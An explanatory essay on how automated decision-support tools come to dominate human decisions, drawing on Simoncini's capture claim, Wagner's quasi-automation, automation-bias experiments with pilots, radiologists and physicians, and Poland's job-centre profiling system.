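# When automated decision-support tools become the real decision-makers: how it happens and how the law analyses it

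## Decision-support tools and the claim that they take over decisions

A decision-support system is software that gives a score, ranking, category or recommendation to the person who formally makes a decision. Judges receive estimates of whether a defendant will reoffend, bank managers receive credit ratings, and officials in welfare offices, prisons and immigration authorities use similar tools. Organisations that buy these systems usually describe them as aids and name a person as the decision-maker. In *L'algoritmo incostituzionale* ("The Unconstitutional Algorithm", 2019), the constitutional law scholar Andrea Simoncini argued that this description tends to become untrue, because the system gradually captures the decision it was meant to assist, until a person still signs but the output determines the result. The claim matters most where a decision can deprive someone of money, a right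 or their liberty, because legal protection often depends on whether a human being really decided.

### A benefit claim from score to suspension

In an invented example, Mrs Dunn cleans offices on irregular hours and receives a housing allowance of 410 euros a month. She has a legal right to it as long as her income stays under a ceiling. The benefits office may suspend payment when it has reasonable doubts about a claimant's income, but it must consider her circumstances first. In April her employer moves its payday, so she receives two wages in one month and none in the next. The office has bought software that compares what claimants declare with what employers report. The software detects the double payment, computes a risk of 87 out of 100 that she has undeclared income, and shows Mr Keller, the official who handles her file, the message "high risk, suspension recommended".

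Keller has forty files to close that day. Below the recommendation are two buttons. One confirms it, and the other opens an empty box for written reasons and sends the file to his team leader for approval. Mrs Dunn wrote to the office about the new payday, and Keller could open her letter in two clicks. He looks at the score and the two wages, finds them consistent, and confirms the recommendation. The notice to Mrs Dunn carries his name and a standard sentence stating that the office has considered her circumstances. The allowance stops and she falls behind with the rent. When she complains, the office replies that an official made the decision and that the score was one factor among several.

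Mrs Dunn's legal position here is her allowance. The term "legal position" covers any right, entitlement, liberty or legally protected interest that a decision can grant, limit or remove, so it would also cover a prisoner's early release or a migrant's permission to stay. Keller's discretion comes from the word "may" in the statute. Discretion is the freedom the law leaves an official or judge to weigh the circumstances of a case and choose whether, when and how to act. Keller could have suspended the allowance, waited a month, or asked for a payslip. If the statute had required him to stop the allowance whenever declared and reported income differ, he would have had no discretion, and a machine applying the rule would have taken none from him.

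Pressing the other button would have been an override, a decision that departs from the tool's output. Engineers call Keller a human in the loop because the system needs a person's input before it produces its result. The term describes his place in the process but very little of what he does there.

The office also owns software that typed the notice and stored a copy. In a later chapter on public administration, *Amministrazione digitale algoritmica. Il quadro costituzionale*, Simoncini distinguishes programs that only give an official act its form from programs that determine its content. Capture concerns programs that determine content, such as the scoring tool.

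### Support, full automation and quasi-automation

If Keller reads the file, weighs the score against the letter and could decide either way, the software supports his decision. If the benefits office removes him and lets the same software stop payments, it has fully automated the decision. *Il linguaggio dell'intelligenza artificiale e la tutela costituzionale dei diritti* (Simoncini, 2023) gives everyday examples across this range. A criminal judge fixes a sentence with the help of a rating of low, medium or high risk, a radiologist writes a report after seeing a machine's draft, and a delivery platform automatically ranks its riders and assigns them jobs. Simoncini judges that the great majority of existing applications assist a decision rather than replace it.

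Ben Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control* (2019) uses the term quasi-automation for processes in which a person formally decides but only rubber-stamps the result of an otherwise automatic process. In one of his examples, border control software combines airline passenger records with social media data, estimates how likely a traveller is to belong to a group of criminals, and points police officers to people worth searching. Officers may in theory ignore the output, but Wagner thinks they rarely do. The EU border agency Frontex put the average time for judging a traveller at 12 seconds, and police forces can also use the result of any search to check whether the system targets the right people. His evidence is thin, because the 12-second figure concerns travellers in general and his account of officers' habits draws on conversations with people who know the field.

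Wagner proposes distinguishing a real reviewer from a rubber stamp by the conditions of the work. Little time per case, weak qualifications, poor support and a system that makes the person adapt to it all point towards quasi-automation. The reviewer needs all the relevant information and the authority to change the decision, and should use that authority regularly. Heavy personal liability is a less obvious sign of quasi-automation, because an organisation may keep a person in the process mainly to have somebody to blame when the system fails. By these signs, Keller's position is poor but not hopeless. He can depart from the recommendation if a supervisor approves, and he has access to the information but is given no time to read it.

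The test of regular use needs care because the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the tool's output, can also be high when the tool is good and the reviewer, having checked, finds no reason to depart from it. Wagner infers that a person who only very rarely disagrees with the machine probably lacks real agency, but that may not be true of such a reviewer. If 95 of every 100 warnings were sound, a conscientious Keller would confirm about 95 and a careless Keller would confirm all 100. They would differ only in how they handled the few bad warnings, and an overall rate close to 100 per cent can hide that difference.

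The label matters legally because many rules on automated decisions apply only when no human takes part. An organisation that involves Keller may therefore escape them, even if he adds nothing to the decision. Wagner wants legislators to extend those rules to quasi-automated decisions. He also objects that the law tends to blame either a human or a machine. In his border example, the police officer answers personally for a mistaken search, while no framework covers the developers of the software that prompted it.

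The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, has since taken up the idea. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) applies Wagner's term to human decisions that a system's recommendations influence. This is looser than his definition, since nearly every useful tool influences somebody, and a person who weighs a score carefully is not just approving it automatically. The practical advice is more precise. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS proposes a presumption of "automation by default", under which the organisation should treat the system as if it operated autonomously and arrange effective human oversight to match. The EDPS offers this as guidance and disclaims any legal interpretation.

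The EDPS's example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, in northern England, deployed in 2017 to classify suspects as at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say. The EDPS cites observers who reported that the scores guided the choice between charging a suspect and releasing them onto a rehabilitation programme called Checkpoint. It treats this as a classic case of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it properly. The EDPS gives no figures for how often officers departed from the score, so its account shows that the tool influenced decisions but not whether officers had stopped making them.

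### The capture claim and its four reasons

Simoncini reached his claim through the non-exclusivity principle, which holds that an algorithm may contribute to a decision affecting a person but may not be its only basis. European data protection law contains a version of it, and Simoncini finds the same idea in American case law. He considers the principle powerless against what he calls the overwhelming practical force of the algorithm. He writes that an automatic system, once introduced into a human decision process, "tende, nel tempo, a catturare la decisione stessa" (tends, over time, to capture the decision itself). He attributes this to practical convenience, not to scientific value, predictive accuracy or technical reliability.

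On this account, a bad tool can take over a decision as easily as a good one. An official who follows a score because it is right more often than he is has a reason connected with getting cases right, but if he follows it to save twenty minutes, his reason has nothing to do with Mrs Dunn's case.

An official who decides alone must examine the file and explain the result in writing. Simoncini argues that an automatic evaluation relieves the official of both burdens by supplying an answer and something to cite in support of it. *Reason Giving without Reasoners* (2025), an article on the Australian public-law blog AUSPUBLAW, discusses the burden on agencies. Most administrative actions need a rationale when they are taken, so agencies insert a person into the process, and that person's time reduces the savings that advocates of automation promised. Agencies therefore have an incentive to keep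 the human part short. The article makes an exception for simple, low-stakes matters, such as an online application for a sport fishing licence, where a prompt appeal to a person can be enough. A decision that affects a family's rent is unlikely to qualify.

A score also makes a decision look better founded. According to Simoncini, a decision-maker who adopts the output can present the result as scientific or neutral. He likens predictive algorithms to the oracle in Greek tragedy, which is always right and never gives reasons. Judicial administrations in the United States have added to this effect by strongly encouraging risk-assessment tools as a way to make decisions more efficient and reliable. Keller can tell Mrs Dunn that the system found a high risk, which sounds weightier than saying that her wages looked odd to him. Simoncini calls this authority unfounded, which is too sweeping,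 because a tool may have a good record that someone has tested. But an official who has never seen that record is relying on the appearance of science, whether or not the tool is good.

The suggested answer also works as a default, the option that takes effect unless someone makes the effort to change it. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the theory of nudging in 2008, stressed the power of defaults, and Simoncini applies their idea to automatic suggestions. The decision-maker may depart from the suggestion, but only with considerable effort and at some risk. In his later work, Simoncini gives the example of a bank manager who decides on a loan with an automated profile of the customer in front of him. The manager has the final decision, but he must ask a superior for authorisation to depart from the profile. According to the EDPS, operators also hold back from overriding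 a system for fear that it may later prove to have been right. If Keller wrongly confirms the suggestion, he was following the office's own tool, but if he overrides it and Mrs Dunn turns out to have hidden income, the mistake is his alone.

Simoncini's remaining reason is that it is hard to prove afterwards that a decision rested only on an algorithm. A person who tries often faces a *probatio diabolica*, a proof that is almost impossible to supply. The decision-maker can always answer that he merely consulted the tool and independently came to agree with it, which is what the benefits office told Mrs Dunn. This difficulty does not push Keller towards the confirm button, as the other reasons do, but it removes a consequence that might have held him back. As a partial remedy, Simoncini suggests that courts accept that a human took part only when the decision-maker can state his own reasons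 for following the evaluation, or can at least give information about the logic behind it.

None of this requires artificial intelligence. Simoncini sees the legal presumption, by which the law infers an unproved fact from a proved one, as the forerunner of automated prediction, and mentions Italian tax assessments that estimate income from statistical averages. A crude rule on a screen could influence decisions in practice as much as a machine-learning model. The newer models add another difficulty, since even their programmers may be unable to explain a given output.

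Simoncini's later chapter makes a weaker claim, that an automatic system tends to capture the decision "or at least" to make it extremely difficult to disregard. If a score is merely hard to disregard, some officials will still disregard it, and a better screen or a lighter caseload could help more of them do so. If the system eventually captures the decision, such measures only delay that outcome. Simoncini seems to lean towards the second view. Italian administrative courts have insisted that technology must remain the servant of the official, and he answers that its practical force tends to turn the master into a servant. He asks whether an administration with slow, repetitive procedures and an unbearable backlog could resist automation that is fast and often effective. He still does not want public bodies to give up the tools. He considers a ban unrealistic and expects considerable savings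 from automating routine work.

### Two routes into a decision

Simoncini describes two ways in which technology turns from a tool into a decision-maker. On the direct route, people expressly ask an automated system to decide or to make an evaluation for them. On the indirect route, they still decide for themselves, but automated systems supply more and more of the knowledge they use. He calls the indirect route less perceptible and far more important, but largely sets it aside as too large a subject for the article. He gives the example of people looking up the weather, a route, a medical question or a political story through a few commercial platforms and then acting on what they find. A patient choosing a doctor may likewise consider only those on the first page of search results.

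The benefits case involves both routes. The office asked for an evaluation of Mrs Dunn, which is the direct route, where Simoncini also places the risk scores that American judges consult in sentencing. But most of what Keller knew about her came through the same screen, which showed him two wages while her letter stayed in its folder. Had the software computed no score and simply displayed the two wages under a red heading, he might well have done the same. A rule that covers only the moment at which a system "decides" would not cover this influence. The EDPS similarly says that before a decision-support system makes any recommendation, its software has already determined, through a series of steps, which data are relevant and what to infer from them.

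Lawyers are troubled when a tool becomes a decision-maker because much legal doctrine assumes the two are different. In the Aristotelian tradition that Simoncini draws on, a means contributes to an event without exercising any autonomy or discretion, while an agent starts the course of action and answers for it. After a death on the road, for example, people used to blame the driver, not the car. Theories of fault, legal capacity and administrative discretion all rely on this distinction. If Keller's confirmation adds nothing of his own, the law still identifies him as the agent, although he has functioned more like a part of the machine.

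### Whose freedom is at stake

When people say these tools threaten freedom, they may mean the freedom of quite different people. When Keller stops weighing cases, he stops using his discretion. He may not mind, since the day goes faster. But the law gave him discretion so that somebody would notice circumstances such as a moved payday, not for his own enjoyment, and Mrs Dunn suffers the consequences when he stops doing so.

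Mrs Dunn's interest is in her legal position, which does not always depend on whether Keller keeps his discretion. The software might determine every one of Keller's decisions and still reach the right result for her. She would keep her allowance but lose the individual consideration that the law promised her. Keller might also ignore a low score and suspend her payment because he dislikes her. She would then lose 410 euros even though the tool had not taken over his decision. Evidence that a tool dominates an office is therefore no proof that claimants fare worse, and officials' freedom to ignore a tool does not guarantee claimants fair treatment.

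A private user who lets a navigation app choose the road, or who accepts a health app's advice to stay at home, is both the decision-maker and the person chiefly affected. This user has no statutory discretion to exercise on behalf of others and owes nobody an explanation. The user may, however, lose self-determination, in that the choice is no longer their own. Simoncini's article treats these situations, from search engines to prison sentences, as parts of one development. His argument is legally strongest where someone holding public power decides about another person.

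### The consent objection

An obvious objection to the capture claim is that people accept these tools, and many welcome them. On the ordinary view, a restriction of freedom is something that others impose on a person against their will. But the user installed the app. The agency asked for the score because it expected a score to be more neutral and better supported by evidence than an official's impression. Nobody forced Keller to press the button, and Mrs Dunn herself may have ticked a box agreeing to automated processing. If everybody agreed, it is hard to say whose freedom was restricted.

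Simoncini answers that the consent is often a "mera fictio", a mere fiction. Users who refuse lose access to services they have come to depend on in daily life. The company is far more powerful than the user, and in his view the signature serves only to protect the seller from civil liability. In a later chapter he adds that during the COVID-19 lockdowns some platforms, such as video-call services, became practically indispensable to people's rights to work, education and health. Refusal is even harder in dealings with the state, because a statute or regulation often obliges people to submit to an algorithmic procedure, and a claimant like Mrs Dunn has no other benefits office to go to.

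Another reply is that different freedoms are at stake, so neither Keller's willingness to use the score nor the agency's can replace Mrs Dunn's consent. Consent also covers only what the person understood the arrangement to be. A claimant who agrees that software will assist an official has not agreed that it will make the decision. If the software takes over gradually, as is claimed, there would be no obvious point at which to ask her again.

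For private users the objection remains fairly strong. A driver who knows that the navigation app sometimes errs, and who could read a map instead, has a real choice and may choose not to think about the route. Simoncini's examples of fictitious consent are services that people can hardly do without, so the argument weakens as alternatives become easier to find. The argument regains some strength on the indirect route. Users who do not notice how a platform selected and ordered the information cannot accept or refuse that selection, and because no one coerces them, they have no occasion to protest.

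### A prediction that evidence can test

A claim about what systems tend to do over time can be tested by observation, but Simoncini's article does not test it. It discusses a Wisconsin sentence for which the judge consulted a risk score, and an Italian ministry that let software assign teachers to schools. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence on the ground that independent factors also supported it. The ministry had handed the assignments entirely to the software, so there was no human decision for the system to take over gradually. Neither example compares the same decision-makers soon after a tool was introduced and several years later.

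It would be evidence of capture if officials overrode a tool less often in the years after their office adopted it, although neither the tool nor the cases had changed. The evidence would be stronger if they also confirmed outputs that plainly conflicted with the file, as Keller did although the letter was two clicks away. It would be evidence against capture if staff ignored the tool from the start, or overrode it more often as they learned where it goes wrong.

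Simoncini's explanation can be tested by comparing two offices with equally convenient screens, one showing a reliable score and the other a poor one, where officials in both can find out how past cases ended. If convenience drives their behaviour, officials should follow both scores to much the same extent. If they follow the reliable score and drop the poor one, they are still judging the tool, and a high agreement rate in the office with the reliable score reflects well-founded trust. The softened version of the claim, that a tool is "extremely difficult" to disregard, is harder to refute because it is compatible with a fair number of overrides. A researcher who wants to test it has to decide in advance how many overrides would count against it.

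## How a recommendation changes the judgement of the person who reads it

Psychologists study deference to machines by giving people a tool, planting errors in its output and counting how often people repeat those errors. These experiments can show how closely people follow a tool from the start, and whether they do so because they trust it or because following it is easier. They are too short to show whether a tool gains influence over years.

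### The steps inside one decision

In the housing allowance example, Mr Keller read the recommendation before he had formed his own view. Psychologists call the likely effect anchoring, in which a person starts from the first value they see and adjusts too little. Keller started at 87 out of 100 and would have needed reasons to go lower. Without the score, he would have started from the fact that a cleaner's wages had arrived on odd dates.

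The output also affected which evidence he checked. The warning concerned income, so he checked the wages but not the letter. The wages seemed to confirm the score, but the software had computed the score from those same wages, so he learned nothing new. Even opening the letter might not have changed the result. Researchers who study automated aids have found that people sometimes read contradictory information and discount it in favour of the machine, and sometimes look at it without taking it in.

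Once the score and the wages agree, Keller is likely to feel surer of the result. He may also feel less responsible for checking it, because the system appears to have done so already.

Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows a tool's wrong output, from errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the tool did not flag it. Keller committed an error of commission when he stopped Mrs Dunn's allowance. Suppose the software searches only for overpayments, and the next claimant receives too little. No warning appears, so Keller closes the file and makes an error of omission. That claimant also loses money, but receives no notice and so has nothing to contest.

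### Students, pilots and a monitoring aid

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the same design in detail. Eighty students flew a simplified flight simulation, following a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Over eight trials, they had to press a button in response to 100 events. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response, but it gave no alert for six events and a wrong instruction for six others. The researchers had told these students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and the map were always right.

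Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not flag, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although they could have caught each error by checking the gauges or the map. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

The aid nevertheless improved overall performance. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it, because it helped them more on the 88 ordinary events than it harmed them on the rest. Skitka points out that their performance almost exactly matched the aid's reliability of 88 per cent. An office that measured only overall accuracy would see an improvement and could easily overlook the new errors.

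The aid was right about 94 per cent of the time on each of the two measures, but the students put the figure at about 82 per cent, so overrating it was not why they followed it. Those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66, where 1 is a perfect match). This fits Simoncini's view that convenience drives deference. But students who thought the aid often gave wrong instructions followed fewer of them, so their opinion of the tool also had some effect. The students answered these questions after the trials, and some may have been rationalising their own mistakes.

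In a second experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, some alone and some in pairs. Those in pairs made as many errors as those working alone, and adding the word "Verify" to each instruction did not reduce errors either. On average, the students followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. If the benefits office asked a colleague to countersign each suspension, that colleague would read the same warning as Keller and might be no more likely to open the letter.

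Professional pilots made similar mistakes. According to Aviation Today, the researchers reminded pilots that five other indicators of an engine fire were available, then showed them a false fire message on a simulated flight. Virtually all of them shut down the engine, although they later said in a questionnaire that the message alone would not justify doing so. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that some pilots of highly automated aircraft "remembered" seeing expected cues that had never appeared. An official who insists that he considered the whole file may likewise be sincere but mistaken.

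### Radiologists and a suggested category

Much of the later research has been on doctors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

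Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81 to 25 per cent for moderately experienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent for very experienced ones. Experience reduced the effect, but even very experienced readers misjudged more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that made an image look more suspicious than it was. In a benefits office, the equivalent mistake would be treating an honest claimant as a suspect.

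The study compared right suggestions with wrong ones, and the radiologists never read without a suggestion. The fall from 80 to 20 per cent therefore does not measure how much worse they did with wrong suggestions than they would have done alone.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in diagnosis, describes a small study of omission errors in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71 per cent unaided and 39 per cent with the AI. Eye tracking showed that their gaze changed only when the prompts were wrong. The researchers had deliberately filled the test with errors, so Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs confirming.

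Large trials in real clinics have had more favourable results. In a Swedish screening programme with 105,934 women, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and their reading workload fell by 44 per cent. Sánchez suggests that this is because radiologists can easily check the output, though nobody has yet tested this directly. In breast screening the output points to a spot on the image, and the radiologist can check it by looking there. When the output is a conclusion, such as a recommendation to suspend an allowance, checking it may take as much reasoning as reaching it independently. A message reading "two wages in April, see the claimant's letter" would be much easier to check.

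### Advice that comes with reasons

A score gives an official a number to cite, while a language model can also write the reasons, which an official could copy into the notice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan that tested what happens when such advice is wrong. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the model's own recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with serious errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases.

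Physicians offered the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered the altered ones scored 73.3 per cent, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first group named the right leading diagnosis in 90.5 per cent of cases, against 76.1 per cent in the second. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 per cent of each group chose to consult the model. The averages therefore include physicians who never saw the wrong advice, and the effect on those who read it was probably larger.

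The trial does not show that the physicians would have done better without the model, because both groups had access to it, or that the training was useless, because every participant had received it. In a later trial, 72 trained physicians worked with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, half of which were deliberately wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that cues about the model's accuracy raised scores by 7.6 points, so the way advice appears on the screen can change how people use it.

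It is less clear whether fluent prose makes wrong advice more persuasive than a bare score would. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. A test would have to give some readers a wrong answer as a label and others the same answer with a well-written argument, which neither physician trial did. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* provides some evidence on the form of the reasons. In its randomised experiment, radiologists improved most when the model set out its reasoning step by step. When it listed several possible diagnoses instead, they were more likely to follow incorrect advice.

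Advice does not seem to carry special authority because it comes from a machine. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled for some as coming from AI and for others as coming from a human expert, and accuracy fell by a similar amount in both groups. A confident note from a colleague might have misled Keller just as easily. But the software repeats its mistake for every claimant whose payday moves, whereas a colleague's bad note affects one file.

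### Predicting reoffending with and without a score

Judges and prison staff who estimate the risk of reoffending cannot check their estimates at the time, because the event lies in the future. Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) studied this task in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, using a machine-learning version of RisCanvi, the risk-assessment tool that Catalonia's Justice Department uses for prisoners. They recruited 541 people online and 68 students and professionals with relevant backgrounds, including criminologists, data scientists and Justice Department staff. Each participant read 23 facts about each of 11 former prisoners and estimated the risk of a new violent offence. Some then saw the algorithm's estimate and could revise their own, while control groups never saw it.

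The researchers measured accuracy by the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender receives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. Guessing scores 0.5, and the algorithm scored 0.75 on the cases used after the first round. The students and professionals averaged 0.64 before they saw its estimate and 0.71 afterwards, still slightly worse than the algorithm alone. People recruited online generally improved too.

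The evidence for this improvement has some weaknesses. Few of the differences between the assisted groups and the control groups were statistically significant, meaning too large to be easily explained by chance, and two of the control groups had only 17 members. Participants in the control groups also gave only one estimate per case, so some of the improvement in the assisted groups may have come from looking at the facts a second time.

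People who saw the score usually kept their own estimates. Justice professionals and other specialists in the field revised theirs in 37 per cent of cases, people recruited online in about 26 per cent, and data scientists in 13 per cent. Their confidence barely changed after they saw the score, which suggests that a tool does not always make its readers more confident. Most of the assisted groups wanted less automation at the end of the experiment than at the beginning.

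The participants had to give their own estimate before they saw the algorithm's, so the score could not anchor their first impression of that case. Even so, their first estimates moved closer to the algorithm's as they worked through the cases, probably because they were learning what it would predict. Keller sees the score first, so he may follow it more closely than these participants did. Portela and colleagues did not vary the order, so their results cannot show whether seeing the score first has this effect.

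### Distrust and selective agreement

People also reject tools that perform better than they do. Portela and colleagues cite 2015 work by Dietvorst and others on algorithm aversion, the tendency to stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is more accurate on average than the person. Laboratory work on automated aids has similarly found that a failure affects people's behaviour more than a run of good performance does.

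Physicians may underuse good advice too. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 physicians used either conventional resources alone or the same resources plus GPT-4. Sánchez reports that the median score for diagnostic reasoning was 74 per cent without the model and 76 per cent with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, so most of the physicians who used it cannot have just adopted its answers. The trial did not measure why. They may have asked poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

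Dutch researchers who looked for deference to automated recommendations in public services found selective trust instead. In one experiment, police officers used a realistic mock-up of a system that predicts where crime will occur. *'Just like I thought'* reports that they trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and that adding explanations had no effect on their trust. Such officers can correct a faulty system, but they are also likely to ignore a fair one when it contradicts their prejudices.

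In two other Dutch experiments, participants read a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. The researchers attributed the prediction to either an algorithm or a human expert, and participants did not defer more to the algorithm. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and the source of the advice again made no significant difference.

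Selective adherence means following advice when it fits a stereotype and setting it aside otherwise. If Keller believes that cleaners often hide cash income, he may accept a high score for Mrs Dunn at once but open the letter when the claimant has an office job. His own prejudice then decides the case, rather than the tool, and he can cite the score as a respectable justification. The office's agreement rate could be modest, which would suggest that officials use independent judgement, even if they rarely overrode the tool in favour of claimants from one group.

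### When people defer, and how far the results apply to officials

The effort of checking seems to matter more than the difficulty of the task. Skitka's students could have exposed each wrong instruction by looking at another part of the screen, but they were also steering with a joystick, and many did not look. A difficult subject gives people another reason to defer. The EDPS observes that operators who work with complex or specialised data may feel unqualified to challenge a system. An official who understands housing law but not risk modelling could easily feel this way, even though an ordinary fact about a payday would refute the score.

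Expertise offers only partial protection against over-reliance. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best, but in one study, more experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission. The specialists in the RisCanvi experiment revised their estimates more often than anyone else, which may have been good judgement, since the algorithm was usually better than they were. Expertise helps most when it lets a person tell which outputs are wrong.

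The experiments provide little evidence on the effect of stakes, because nobody in them suffered the consequences of a mistake. The participants recruited online for the RisCanvi study could earn a one-pound bonus for accurate predictions. Mosier and colleagues tried to make pilots feel more accountable, but this had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful in the first place.

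How a tool presents its output also affects people's judgement, though the findings do not yet support a simple rule. In the RisCanvi study, participants preferred categories to numbers and predicted more accurately with categories. But an earlier survey experiment found that numbers led to better predictions.

These experiments are not a direct guide to the size of the effects in offices. In the mammography experiment, Dratsch and colleagues made 30 per cent of the test suggestions wrong, a rate that Sánchez notes is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. The physicians in the Pakistani trial received wrong advice in half their cases. A tool that errs less often will lead people into fewer mistakes overall, but they may also check it less because they seldom see it fail.

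Officials may not see the failures. Keller will learn about the payday only if Mrs Dunn complains and somebody tells him the result. A judge who detains a defendant will never find out whether that person would have reoffended if released. Feedback can greatly affect human judgement. Portela and colleagues recall a 2018 experiment by Dressel and Farid in which people recruited online outperformed COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool used in American courts. Those participants learned the true outcome after every prediction. When other researchers removed this feedback, people without algorithmic support did worse than the algorithm.

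The Dutch police experiment most closely resembles the situation of an official with discretion, and its participants deferred selectively, so it is unsafe to assume that officials will copy whatever appears on the screen. The experiments on students and doctors still show that capable people who have been warned that a tool can be wrong will often follow it even when easily available evidence contradicts it. None of these experiments reproduces the caseload and approval rule under which Keller works.

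## How workplaces make agreement the easier course

An employee who suspects a recommendation is wrong still has to do something about it, and the employer largely determines how difficult that is. The fullest record of these difficulties comes from Poland, where every public job centre had to use the same scoring program between 2014 and 2019. Staff could overrule the program, the labour ministry counted how often they did, and sociologists interviewed them about it.

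### Poland's profiles for the unemployed

Before 2014, Polish law gave priority to certain groups of unemployed people, such as the long-term unemployed and the young. These groups covered around 90 per cent of everyone registered, so job centre staff had to choose among them with little legal guidance. The ministry criticised the results as arbitrary and uneven, and introduced "profiling", which it presented as an objective way to match help to need.

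The program used 24 data points. It filled in eight from the person's registration: age, sex, education, work experience, languages, disability, length of unemployment, and any refused offers or missed appointments. After an interview, a client counsellor entered the other 16 by choosing from fixed lists of answers. These included the person's reasons for registering and the obstacles to finding work. Each answer earned between 0 and 8 points, and more points meant poorer prospects. The method involved no machine learning. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, report that women automatically received one point for their sex, and that people who thought the office should find them a job received seven.

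Each person's total placed them in one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. The shares below come from *Profiling von Arbeitslosen* (2018), an article on the website of HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute.

| Profile | Points | Share of the unemployed | Help available |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 22 or fewer | 2% | Job placement; training, business grants and vouchers only in justified cases |
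| II | 23 to 59 | 65% | Nearly the full range, including placement, training, apprenticeships and subsidised jobs |
| III | 60 or more | 33% | Integration programmes, outsourced services and supported employment, which few offices provided |

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska estimate that between 300,000 and 400,000 people a year were in profile III and so had little or no access to help. The profile's one advantage was that people in it kept their free health insurance without having to look for work.

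The counsellor could change the result, but had to type a justification, and the program recorded the change. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite early ministry figures showing that 49.3 per cent of counsellors had changed a result at least once, but that only 0.58 per cent of all profiles had been changed. A later count was higher, but still below 4 per cent.

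### Too few minutes per case

In 2014 each counsellor had an average of 234 unemployed clients. The average profiling interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question. Interviews were most rushed at the start, when offices had to profile everyone already registered, but about 69 per cent still took four minutes or less in 2015.

Counsellors coped by skipping questions whose answers they thought they knew. A counsellor might see that someone had turned down several jobs and record a lack of motivation, although the person might have had good reasons or might since have changed. The ministry feared that people would lie to get a better result and had advised counsellors to hide the list of answers, so the person could not see or correct a mistake. One man told the researchers that he did not know which profile he had or what the profiles were.

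Lack of time therefore affected the score before the counsellor could disagree with it. The result reflected answers the counsellor had just chosen, and nothing on the screen would have suggested that one of them was a guess. Correcting the guess would have meant repeating part of the interview while the next person waited.

### Targets and bonuses

Job centres that moved more people into work received extra money, which they could pay to staff as bonuses. This gave managers a reason to spend their limited budget on people who were likely to find a job anyway. One manager told the researchers that she urged her staff to use the "justified cases" exception to give training to motivated people in profile I. She called this picking raisins and added, "we get bonuses, so we are happy too".

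People in profile III received much less attention. In one office, counsellors met some of them only twice a year but saw people in profile II as often as once a week. One counsellor considered it a big advantage not to have to look after people in profile III, because this left her time for those she could help.

The bonus gave counsellors little reason to override the program, though it did not reward them for agreeing with it. Moving a man from profile III to profile II would have added a weak candidate to the group whose results the office's money depended on. A target can also favour agreement more directly. If Mr Keller's team leader counted the files he closed each day, every override that had to wait for her approval would lower his total.

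### Reasons required only for disagreement

Counsellors had to write a justification only if they changed the profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska give this as one reason why overrides were so rare, since writing one took time and the ministry could inspect it. A three-minute explanation would have used up more than half the time available for the next interview.

The duty to explain changes in writing was a reasonable response to the ministry's suspicion of favouritism among counsellors, because it let supervisors check whether a change was fair. But favouritism can also lead a counsellor to accept a result. A counsellor who disliked someone could leave that person in profile III without giving a reason.

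People received reasons only if a counsellor had disagreed with the program. Counsellors overrode it in 0.58 per cent of cases, so more than 99 of every 100 profiles had no written justification from a human. Anyone who later asked why the office had put them in profile III could learn at most how many points they had scored.

### Blame for an override

When a counsellor started to change a profile, a warning in green reminded them that "all the changes of profiles are registered in the system". The counsellor had to write a justification immediately and might also face blame alone, which could be far more serious than the extra work.

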